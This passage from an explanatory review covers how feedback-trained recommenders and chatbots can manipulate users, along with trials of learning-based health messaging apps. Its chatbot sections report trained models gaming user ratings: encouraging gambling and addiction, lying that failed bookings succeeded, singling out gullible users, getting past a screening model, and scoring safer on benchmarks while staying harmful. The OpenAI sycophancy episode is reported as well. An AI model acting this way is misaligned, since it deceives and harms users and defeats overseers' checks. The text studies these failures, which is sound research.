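Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article increased the reader's interest in its topic. Readers who liked what they saw used the service more, and others used it less. They trained recommenders to predict clicks in 20 matched pairs of runs, with population-based training used in only one run in each pair. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made them change readers' interests faster and further, and change the mix of readers faster.

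Here too, the researchers built the changes into the simulator, but the comparison shows how much the training method added to them. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, it caused less. A developer who tests a weak early version could therefore miss a problem that appears once the system improves.

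A remedy called context swapping moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any change the first one causes. This brought cooperation down to near-normal levels in most of the small tests, but it did not work well in the news recommender.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

A chatbot has far more ways to influence someone than a feed with three sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot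 on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

They used four settings. At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win a good rating from them.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish, such as to drink or gamble | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
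| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy-style chat, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards considered taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

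Not all real users would reward such advice, so for the therapy-style chats the researchers mixed gameable users with others who gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

In that experiment, the chatbot could read notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on it. The researchers then tested whether it needed such an obvious clue, using equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster than before. In another version, both groups started with identical information, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20%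 of those with others. Removing sensitive details from a user's profile may therefore give little protection, because any detail that predicts good ratings can serve as the clue. The chatbot will also behave harmfully toward some ordinary users by mistake.

Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering" because the chatbot exploits how people already give ratings and does not make lasting changes to their preferences. Feedback gaming also doesn't require a long horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm.

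Language models produced all the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action always enjoyed it. The researchers argue that a few real users probably rate replies in these ways, and that a few are enough for the system to learn the harmful strategy. That is plausible, but real people are less consistent than simulated ones, so the system would have more trouble identifying these users and would learn the strategy more slowly.

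### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-style chats, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so the chatbot looked safer while still giving harmful advice.

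They also had another language model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the therapy-style chats, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the screen. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The screening model often missed this, even though its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

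The public tests would not have revealed the problem. Training on gameable ratings often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Random checks of real conversations could also miss it. If 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them. A developer should therefore test the system separately with the kinds of users who might reward bad behaviour, rather than rely on an average over all users.

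### Later tests, with simulated and real people

The closest later studies test related ideas but do not repeat this experiment exactly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They applied five measures of harmful content to each model, and harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases.

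The most striking increase was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Disinformation fell in the other model's posts. Overall, the increases are fairly consistent, but most are small in absolute terms.

El and Zou also checked one of their simulated results with people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. This is encouraging for using simulation to predict which message people will choose, but it doesn't show that simulated people change their minds or habits as real people do.

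In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions and tested it on real users. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. The version with the strongest training received 28% more hearts than the baseline, an increase from about 0.10% to 0.13% of messages. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

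Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so training on hearts taught the chatbot to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations had a goodbye in every reply. The chatbot learned to end conversations early even though hearts were correlated with users returning. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be especially vulnerable, but the experiment did not test whether the chatbot treated those users differently.

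Repeated training might also cause harm when no one rewards bad behaviour. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a useful way to check this. The researchers keep updating the model while simulated users give only harmless feedback and accept refusals without complaint. If a model became harmful under those conditions, gameable ratings could not be the explanation.

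Developers cannot learn from simulated users how much a chatbot influences real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. A developer needs both measures, because a model may try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds without using any of the tactics being counted.

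### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The company's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

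The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made sycophancy worse. The other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The company describes this as an early assessment and doesn't estimate how much each change contributed.

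Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

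OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate agreeable answers higher, training will make the model more agreeable, and the test will count this as an improvement. When Meta's character chatbot learned to exploit its reward model, the company noticed because real engagement did not rise as predicted. OpenAI had no such warning because its A/B results agreed with the reward.

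*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. The episode confirms that training on real users' ratings can contribute to a harmful change in a widely used product, and that ordinary tests can miss it. Neither account shows that the update singled out vulnerable users or changed anyone's lasting preferences.

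### What health test-beds leave out

Health researchers also test their programs on simulated users before a trial, but mainly to see whether a program can learn from scarce, noisy data and improve the behaviour it targets. The simulated users in Oralytics, for example, could tire of messages, but they could not come to care more about their teeth, feel guilty or start to depend on reminders. A simulator that doesn't model such changes can't show whether the program would cause them.

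Sam, the smoking coach, is a partial exception because its simulated smokers could become more willing to do the activities. But the simulation included no harmful changes, such as a loss of confidence.

Health researchers could adapt the test for polarisation to look for such changes. Suppose a simulated woman walks at 30% of decision times without a message and 40% with one. Each message makes her a little less likely to walk unprompted, until she does so only 15% of the time, though she still walks 40% of the time after a message.

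Comparing how often the simulated user walks with and without messages would show that the benefit of a message had grown from 10 to 25 percentage points. A bandit would then tend to send more messages, and its developers might think it was getting better at helping her. In a second run with her growing dependence on messages switched off, the benefit would stay at 10 points. If all messages stopped at the end of the first run, she would walk only half as often as she did before using the app, which would also reveal her dependence.

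The same simulator could include the change the designers hope for, a lasting habit of walking. Her unprompted walking would then rise, the measured benefit of each message would shrink, and a bandit would tend to send fewer messages. The main difficulty is choosing how quickly dependence or habit grows in the simulation. Developers can try a range of plausible speeds, but they need data from real users to find out which is right.

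## Running a trial to see whether messages change behaviour

To learn how real people respond to messages, researchers have to send some and withhold others at random. In a conventional trial, they assign each person to one group for the whole study and compare the groups. In a *micro-randomised trial*, they randomise each person again at every decision time, often hundreds of times, and compare behaviour after a message with behaviour when none was sent. Each participant then serves as their own control (Mitra, Kroeger and colleagues, 2023, *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*).

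### Randomising every message

The first HeartSteps trial had 44 participants and lasted six weeks. Five times a day, at times each participant had chosen, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up sitting, or nothing. The researchers then counted steps over the next 30 minutes. The app made up to 210 random choices per person, about 9,200 in all, so even this small trial could detect the effects of single messages.

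On average, a walking suggestion added 59 steps, an increase of 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. Comparing only people with and without the app could not have separated the effects of the two kinds of suggestion. The effect of walking suggestions shrank as the weeks passed. At the start of the trial, a suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the usual number. Mitra and colleagues describe a similar decline among university students who received motivational texts for six weeks.

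Such a decline is hard to interpret. People may have begun to ignore the suggestions, or, like the simulated walker who formed a habit, they may have begun to walk more without them. If the number of steps people take when the app sends no suggestion stays flat over time, they are probably ignoring the suggestions. If that number rises, they may be forming a habit, or they may be walking more because the weather is warmer. Researchers need a separate group without the app to distinguish the effect of habit from that of weather.

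A short measurement window can also mislead. Suppose a woman who walks every evening gets a suggestion at midday and takes her walk then instead. The trial records extra walking in the half hour after the message, although she walks no more that day than she would have without it.

The random choices also cover only part of the app. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes a year-long HeartSteps trial in which everyone also has a planning tool, a progress display and a weekly activity goal. The app sets each new goal 20 minutes above what the person did the week before, up to 150 minutes. If these features produce most of the app's benefit, the trial could find that the suggestions add little even though the app as a whole helps a great deal.

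Mitra and colleagues planned a longer-term trial for people with heart disease. It randomises messages during two 90-day periods that begin six months apart, to check whether messages sent in the second period still affect steps over the next three hours. The researchers also track resting heart rate, a more lasting outcome. But all participants are on the same intensive lifestyle programme, so a fall in the group's heart rate would not show that the messages had helped.

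Researchers can combine the two designs. The VALENTINE study compared cardiac rehabilitation patients with and without a messaging app, using the distance they could walk in six minutes as its main outcome. Within the app group, the researchers also randomised each of 112 patients four times a day to receive a message or no message (HCPLive, 2024). Among those with an Apple Watch, steps in the hour after a message were about 10% higher during the first 30 days, though this was only a trend.

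### Google's trial on Fitbit

None of these designs shows whether a program that learns does better than one that doesn't. To find out, researchers need to compare a group that gets messages from a learning program with groups that get them from other sources. Google did this with users of its Fitbit app in a trial called PEARL. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results.

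The researchers enrolled 13,463 adults in the United States who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups for 60 days:

- The *control* group received no study messages.
- The *random* group received one message a day, with its theme and time chosen at random.
- The *fixed* group received one message a day under rules set by a survey at the start.
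- The *learning* group received one message a day, chosen by a contextual bandit.

All four groups kept Fitbit's ordinary notifications, including reminders to move, so even the control group received some prompts.

The study used a bank of about 155 messages covering six themes, such as planning, the benefits of exercise and having somewhere to walk. Messages went out at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., so the bandit chose among 12 combinations of theme and time. Unlike the programs in HeartSteps and Oralytics, it had no option to send nothing, so it could not learn to leave someone alone.

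The fixed rules sent more messages about whatever a person found hardest. Someone who scored 2 out of 5 on planning and 4 on ability had "barrier scores" of 3 and 1, so they received planning messages three times as often as ability messages.

The bandit's reward was the relative change in steps:

reward = (steps in the 24 hours after the message − usual steps) ÷ usual steps

Each person's usual step count was calculated from the month before the trial, separately for weekdays and weekends and for morning and afternoon messages. The reward was the number of extra steps divided by this usual count, so an extra 500 steps gave a reward of 0.2 for someone who usually walked 2,500 and about 0.07 for someone who usually walked 7,500. Because steps were counted over a full day, moving an evening walk to the afternoon did not increase the reward.

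Every week, the program updated its predictions using data from the whole learning group. Every night, it chose each person's next message, sometimes at random to keep exploring. The paper is inconsistent about how often choices were random. Its definition of the exploration setting implies 70–80% of the time, but its remark that a lower setting meant more exploration suggests 20–30%. If the higher figure is right, the learning group's messages differed little from the random group's.

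### What PEARL found

The analysis covers 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled. Some of the others withdrew, some wore their trackers too rarely, and some turned out to walk too much to qualify. The average daily steps were as follows.

| Group | People analysed | Month before | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,813 | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random | 1,902 | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
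| Fixed | 2,003 | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Learning | 1,993 | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

The control group received no study messages but still increased its walking by 390 steps a day in the first month, perhaps because spring had arrived or because joining a study motivated people. The learning group increased its walking by 676 steps a day. Without a control group, Google might have credited the program with the entire 676-step increase.

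Lee and colleagues estimate that the learning group's daily step count rose by 296 more than the control group's in month one and by 210 more, or about two minutes of walking, in month two. In month one, the learning group also led the random group by 218 steps and the fixed group by 238, and both leads were statistically significant. In month two, these leads fell to 147 and 135, and neither was significant.

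The trial's primary tests, listed in the Methods section, are four comparisons for month two. The P values below are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Primary comparison | Difference in daily steps | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|
| Random against control | +63 | 0.60 |
| Fixed against random | +12 | 0.88 |
| Learning against random | +147 | about 0.2 |
| Learning against fixed | +135 | about 0.2 |

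None of the four listed comparisons was significant. The comparison between learning and control is not on the list, but the abstract reports its significant result under the heading of prespecified primary analyses. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude the trial had succeeded on its main test, although the paper's conclusion states that the primary outcome was not significant.

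Based on its standard error, the lead over random messages has a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to 309 steps. The true advantage in month two could have been zero or larger than in month one, so this result doesn't show that learning was useless. With a standard error this large, a trial would fail to detect a real advantage of 140 steps more often than not.

It is also unclear whether the benefit faded. An earlier version of the paper, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), concluded that "effects may not be expected to last long". The published version suggests that the reward was the cause, because it covered only the next 24 hours and gave no credit for keeping people active later. But in a model of daily steps, the learning group's lead over the control group shrank by only 0.6 steps a day, which chance could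 easily explain (P = 0.70). A longer trial would have helped more than further analysis of these 60 days.

The evidence is weaker still because Google registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov only after it had ended. Registering a trial in advance commits researchers to a main comparison before they see any results. Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating PEARL*) partly made up for this by putting a protocol on another public registry in the year of the trial. The published list of primary tests also doesn't seem chosen to make the program look good, since all four failed.

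The missing data is a bigger concern. The analysis includes only people who recorded at least 500 steps on at least seven days in each month, a rule that excluded 1,511 participants. After all exclusions and withdrawals, 55% of the control group remained, compared with 57% of the random group and 59% of each of the other two. A statistical test showed that the data was not missing completely at random. If a message annoyed someone so much that they stopped wearing the tracker, for example, their steps would drop out of the average and the messages would look better than they were. The researchers ran a supplementary analysis that fills in missing values, but any such method relies on assumptions about people who have stopped supplying data.

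### Did the program learn about individuals?

Compared with the random group, the learning group received about 10% more messages about ability and 7% more afternoon messages. Earlier step patterns, weight and age had the most influence on the program's predictions. The program changed what it sent, but it could have done much of that by learning what works for most people.

Users also rated messages about places to be active less favourably than ability messages (79% positive, compared with 90%). Their comments suggest that some of the messages about places relied on pavements or stairs that people did not have. The fixed rules sent many messages about places, so the learning program may have outperformed the rules partly by avoiding a weak theme, which the designers could have rewritten or dropped.

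To show that personalisation helps, a trial would have to compare the learning program with the best single plan for everyone. PEARL had no group that received such a plan. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling to assess a related question, whether a learning program has really personalised its choices. This check is useful because a program that learns from noisy data will treat people differently even when they all respond in the same way.

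Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In PEARL's closing survey, 78% of respondents in the learning group said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family starting to exercise, but so did 49% of respondents in the control group, who had received none. Few people answered, and only 27% completed the closing questions about motivation.

### One program, two thousand people

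PEARL's program learned from everyone in its group at once, which speeds up learning but complicates the statistics. If many people respond well to afternoon messages in the third week, the program sends other people more afternoon messages in the fourth. The messages each person gets, and therefore how much they walk, then depend on how other participants behaved earlier.

Standard analyses assume that participants are independent. When they aren't, the standard errors and P values can be too small. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their model of daily steps and call those results exploratory. The same concern applies to their monthly comparisons, including the significant ones, because these also treat the 1,993 people in the learning group as independent.

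In one sense, the program went through the learning process only once in the trial. If chance patterns in the early data had led it to a worse policy, everyone in the group would have received worse messages for weeks. In a second trial of the same design, the program could settle on a different policy and produce a different result. The usual confidence interval does not account for this variation.

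One remedy is to divide the learning group into, say, 20 groups of 100 people, each with its own copy of the program, and see how much the results vary between groups. Each copy then has less data, so it learns more slowly. A program that learns only from one person's data avoids the problem altogether, but it may take months to learn anything useful.

### Random messages or no messages

The earlier DIAMANTE trial also compared learning with random selection. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) studied people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. They planned for 276 participants but analysed 168, partly because the pandemic disrupted recruitment. The control group received a weekly question about mood. The random group could also receive two texts a day, one giving feedback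 on their steps and one offering motivation. A learning program chose the kind and timing of these texts for the adaptive group.

In the adaptive group, daily steps rose by an average of 3.6 with each day of the trial, compared with 0.8 in the control group and 0.35 in the random group. By the end, these trends amounted to gains of 606, 136 and 59 steps a day, respectively. The adaptive group's trend was significantly steeper than the other two.

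This result is less impressive because the groups started at different levels. On the first day, the adaptive group averaged 2,277 steps, the random group 3,471 and the control group 3,701. The fitted trend lines start closer together, but the adaptive group's is still the lowest. At the end of 24 weeks, the lines reach about 3,800 steps for the adaptive group, 3,760 for the random group and 3,620 for the control group. So the adaptive group may have improved mostly by catching up. The statistical model also includes a separate starting level for each person but not a separate trend, which can make a difference in trends look more certain than it is.

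The adaptive group also received about 18% more texts than the random group. The random group got no motivational text on 24% of occasions and no feedback on 20%, compared with 9% and 6% for the adaptive group. The program may have learned that more texts produce more steps, which is not personalisation. The extra texts may also have affected the measurements, since phones counted the steps and people who expect a text may carry their phones more. Among participants recruited online, the three groups did not differ significantly.

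*Supplementary Information C*, a set of trial summaries, describes a 17-person trial that kept the number of messages equal. An app called MyBehavior gave everyone ten activity suggestions a day, either generic or chosen by a learning program. After three weeks, the learned suggestions led to about 10 more minutes of walking a day, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly zero to 19 minutes.

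*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a trial of text messages about taking medicine. The researchers gave electronic pill bottles to 60 people with type 2 diabetes and followed them for six months. For 29 of them, a contextual bandit chose a daily text, and its reward was the share of that day's doses the person took. The only texts the other 31 received were an introduction and occasional reminders to connect their bottles.

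Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education and number of medicines, the estimate rose to 13.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The adjustment is reasonable in such a small trial, but the result is less convincing because the adjustment roughly doubled the estimate.

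REINFORCE provides some evidence that a texting programme with a learning component improves adherence. It can't show that the learning mattered, because no group received generic messages, and an ordinary daily reminder might have worked as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out that group partly to test the programme's largest possible effect.

| Comparison | Where | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
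|---|---|---|---|
| Message or silence at each moment | First HeartSteps trial | A single message has a short-term effect | Whether the whole app helps |
| Learned messages or no study messages | PEARL, REINFORCE | The whole messaging programme has an effect | Whether learning adds anything |
| Learned or random messages | PEARL, DIAMANTE | Choosing messages beats not choosing them | Whether individual tailoring matters; in DIAMANTE, whether extra texts explain it |
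| Learned messages or expert rules | PEARL | Learning beats those particular rules | Whether better rules would do as well |

### From steps to health

Zhao proposes an *evidence ladder* for judging health systems that use reinforcement learning. It has six rungs:

1. *Formulation*: do the states, actions and reward make clinical sense?
2. *Identification*: can past data support the comparison that researchers want to make?
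3. *Estimation*: does the new policy appear better on that data?
4. *Stress testing*: does it hold up under plausible changes, and for different groups of people?
5. *Prospective study*: does it help when people actually use it?
6. *Lifecycle*: does it go on helping after launch?

PEARL, DIAMANTE and REINFORCE are among the few such systems to reach the fifth rung, but they reached it for step counts and pill-taking. Each rung depends on the ones below it, so a good trial result still relies on the assumption, made at the first rung, that the reward is a good stand-in for health. Zhao notes that mobile health studies often measure an immediate response and leave lasting benefit as a separate question.

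In the PEARL paper, Lee and colleagues cite studies in which people who walk more have less heart disease and live longer. Healthy people also find walking easier, so these studies can't show how much 210 extra steps a day would improve a sedentary person's health. The PEARL trial lasted two months and its outcome was the step count, so it doesn't show whether anyone became fitter or kept walking more after the messages stopped. DIAMANTE's main outcome was also steps, although its participants had diabetes and symptoms of depression. REINFORCE came closer to measuring a medical benefit because its participants had already been prescribed the pills, but its main outcome was whether they took them, not their blood sugar.

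A developer who wants to claim a health benefit has to measure one, as VALENTINE did with walking distance. This takes longer and usually needs more people, because many things besides an app's messages affect health.

### Why old records cannot replace a trial

Trials are slow and expensive, but a working app already has records of what it sent and what people did next. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Facebook's Horizon platform made such estimates.

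Raw averages from these records can be misleading. In REINFORCE, adherence averaged 91% on days when people received a text showing how often they had taken their medicine that week, compared with 76% for most other kinds of text. But the program chose who received which text, and it may have sent this one mostly to people who were already taking their pills. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports that people who received nudges for 12 weeks walked 2–6% more than people who did not, and that those who opened more nudges walked more. The second finding is much weaker evidence that nudges work, because keen walkers may open more nudges.

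An app can avoid this problem if it randomises its messages and records the probability of each one. Researchers can then give more weight to records that match the new policy, much as YouTube's recommender does when it learns from old sessions. But there may be too few matching records. Suppose an app chooses at random when to send each day's message, with a 90% chance of morning and a 10% chance of afternoon. To judge a policy of sending only afternoon messages, researchers can use about one in 10 daily records. If they want to judge five days of that policy in a row, they can use only about one in 100,000 five-day records.

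The first HeartSteps trial has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues list the probability of sending no suggestion as 0.4 at each decision time. With five decision times a day, only about 1% of days, and practically no weeks, would pass without a suggestion. The trial can therefore show the effect of adding one suggestion, but it provides almost no direct evidence about what people do when the app sends none for a week.

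Researchers can instead predict the new policy's results with a model of how people respond. These estimates vary less, but their accuracy depends on the model. *Doubly robust* methods combine a model with weighted records. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate and treating any disagreement between them as a finding. Agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the methods share assumptions, for example that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of message and the outcome.

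The more a new policy changes its users, the less useful old records are for evaluating it. Suppose the records come from users who received one message a day, and the new policy sends five. By the third week, users under the new policy may be tired of the app or unable to get started without it, and the old records contain nobody in that condition.

The app and its users also change between studies. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the HeartSteps team used data from the first trial to simulate users and choose a learning algorithm for the second version. The first trial was in Michigan with sedentary adults, while the second version was for people with high blood pressure in Seattle. The original wristband was no longer on sale, and the old data had no measure of app use, which the new algorithm needed. The team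 filled these gaps with assumptions, which is acceptable for choosing what to try next, but then had to test the chosen algorithm on real people.

The team is now designing a third version to improve how people feel about being active, because recent evidence suggests that these feelings do more to keep people active than short bursts of walking do. Step counts, which the earlier versions collected, aren't enough to tell whether a message has changed how someone feels about walking.

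## Measuring whether preferences and habits changed

Suppose that a woman clicks on 20% of the cooking articles in her feed in January and 40% in June. The feed may have given her a taste for cooking, but at least three other explanations fit the same numbers:

- *The feed guesses better.* She has always clicked on half of the baking articles she sees and a tenth of the other cooking articles. Baking made up a quarter of the cooking articles in her feed in January and three-quarters in June. That alone takes her from 20% to 40%.
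- *The supply changed.* Publishers produced better cooking articles in June, and everyone clicked on more of them.
- *She has a habit she regrets.* She opens these articles whenever she is bored and wishes she didn't.

A walking app has the same problem. If a user walks more after six months of messages, she may enjoy walking more, but the app may also be choosing better times to message her, the weather may have improved, or she may dread losing a streak.

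Researchers need other kinds of evidence to tell these explanations apart. For the cooking articles, each explanation predicts roughly the following.

| Explanation | Readers without a personalised feed | Her clicks on a fixed set of old articles | What she says she wants | After personalisation stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New taste | Stay near 20% | Rise | More cooking | Clicks stay up |
| Better guess | Stay near 20% | No change | No change | Clicks drop at once |
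| Changed supply | Also rise | No change | Perhaps more cooking | Clicks stay up |
| Regretted habit | Stay near 20% | Rise | Less cooking | Clicks fall slowly, if at all |

A new taste and a regretted habit look much the same in a user's behaviour. Telling them apart requires asking the user, either now or later, when she can look back on the change.

### Splitting up the rise

A randomised comparison group can help separate the effect of personalisation from other causes of an increase in clicks. In an invented example, 1,000 readers get a personalised feed and another 1,000 get cooking articles chosen at random. Both groups start by clicking on 20% of the cooking articles they see. By June, the personalised group clicks on 40% and the comparison group on 26%, so 6 of the personalised group's 20 extra points come from better articles or from natural drift, the change in readers that would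 have happened anyway.

The operator also inserts some randomly chosen articles into the personalised feeds, and readers of those feeds click on 31% of them. That is 5 points more than the comparison group, so the feed has changed its readers by about that much. The remaining 9 points, from 31% to 40%, come from better selection of articles.

Without a comparison group, the operator could easily mistake drift for influence, as Google could have done in PEARL. But a comparison group gives only an average effect, because nobody can observe what a particular reader would have wanted if she had never used the feed. The 5 points could be a new interest, a regretted habit or a mixture of the two.

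### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains regretted use with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host wonders whether to refill it, since the guest may love chips or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*, the user moves straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The averages are:

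- Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Value to the reflective self = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers the extra items the user consumes because the impulsive self keeps going. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness" and *q* its "span".

Let *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. A platform can double the length of a session in two very different ways.

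| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

The platform records 20 items in both cases. If it makes the content even slightly harder to stop, the user expects to be worse off for opening the app and gives it up. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value. A platform run only to please its users could still choose that setting, because it can measure only session length.

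Making content more moreish can help users, up to a point, if the content that is hardest to stop consuming is also more enjoyable. Short sessions can also be good. Raghavan (2022), summarizing the model, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial, who gets what they need from one clear video but watches for longer if the videos are confusing.

Raghavan suggests using surveys, return visits and tests of features such as autoplay to find out which kind of content a platform has. If people watch much less of something when the next video doesn't start automatically, it is probably moreish.

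The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. This is reasonable for someone who keeps failing to go to bed on time, but less so for someone who feels they ought to prefer documentaries but is happy watching comedy. The model also leaves out how past use changes what people want later, so it can explain why people regret a session but not how they form a habit.

### What people click and what they say they want

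In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked for each tweet whether the person wanted to see others like it.

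Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had ranked highly, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it had ranked highly less than other political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

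The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Readers reported feeling happier with Twitter's ranking, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back, but a ranking can apparently hold people's attention while making them angrier.

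The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person said they wanted, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because fewer came from the other political side and there was less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Following stated preferences could therefore leave people with a more one-sided feed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided.

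These results show a mismatch at one moment, and don't show that Twitter had changed what anyone wanted. The comparison tweets may not be neutral either. People tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so the accounts a long-time user follows may already reflect its influence. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and some people may have tired of answering questions about 20 tweets.

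### Switching the algorithm on and off

In a later experiment on the same platform, by then renamed X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the algorithm on for some people who had been using a chronological feed and off for some who had been using the algorithmic one. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), nearly 5,000 people in the United States took part in 2023, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the feeds for seven weeks.

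Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's opinions in a conservative direction on several current issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no comparable effect, which suggests that its influence on opinions lasted after it stopped running.

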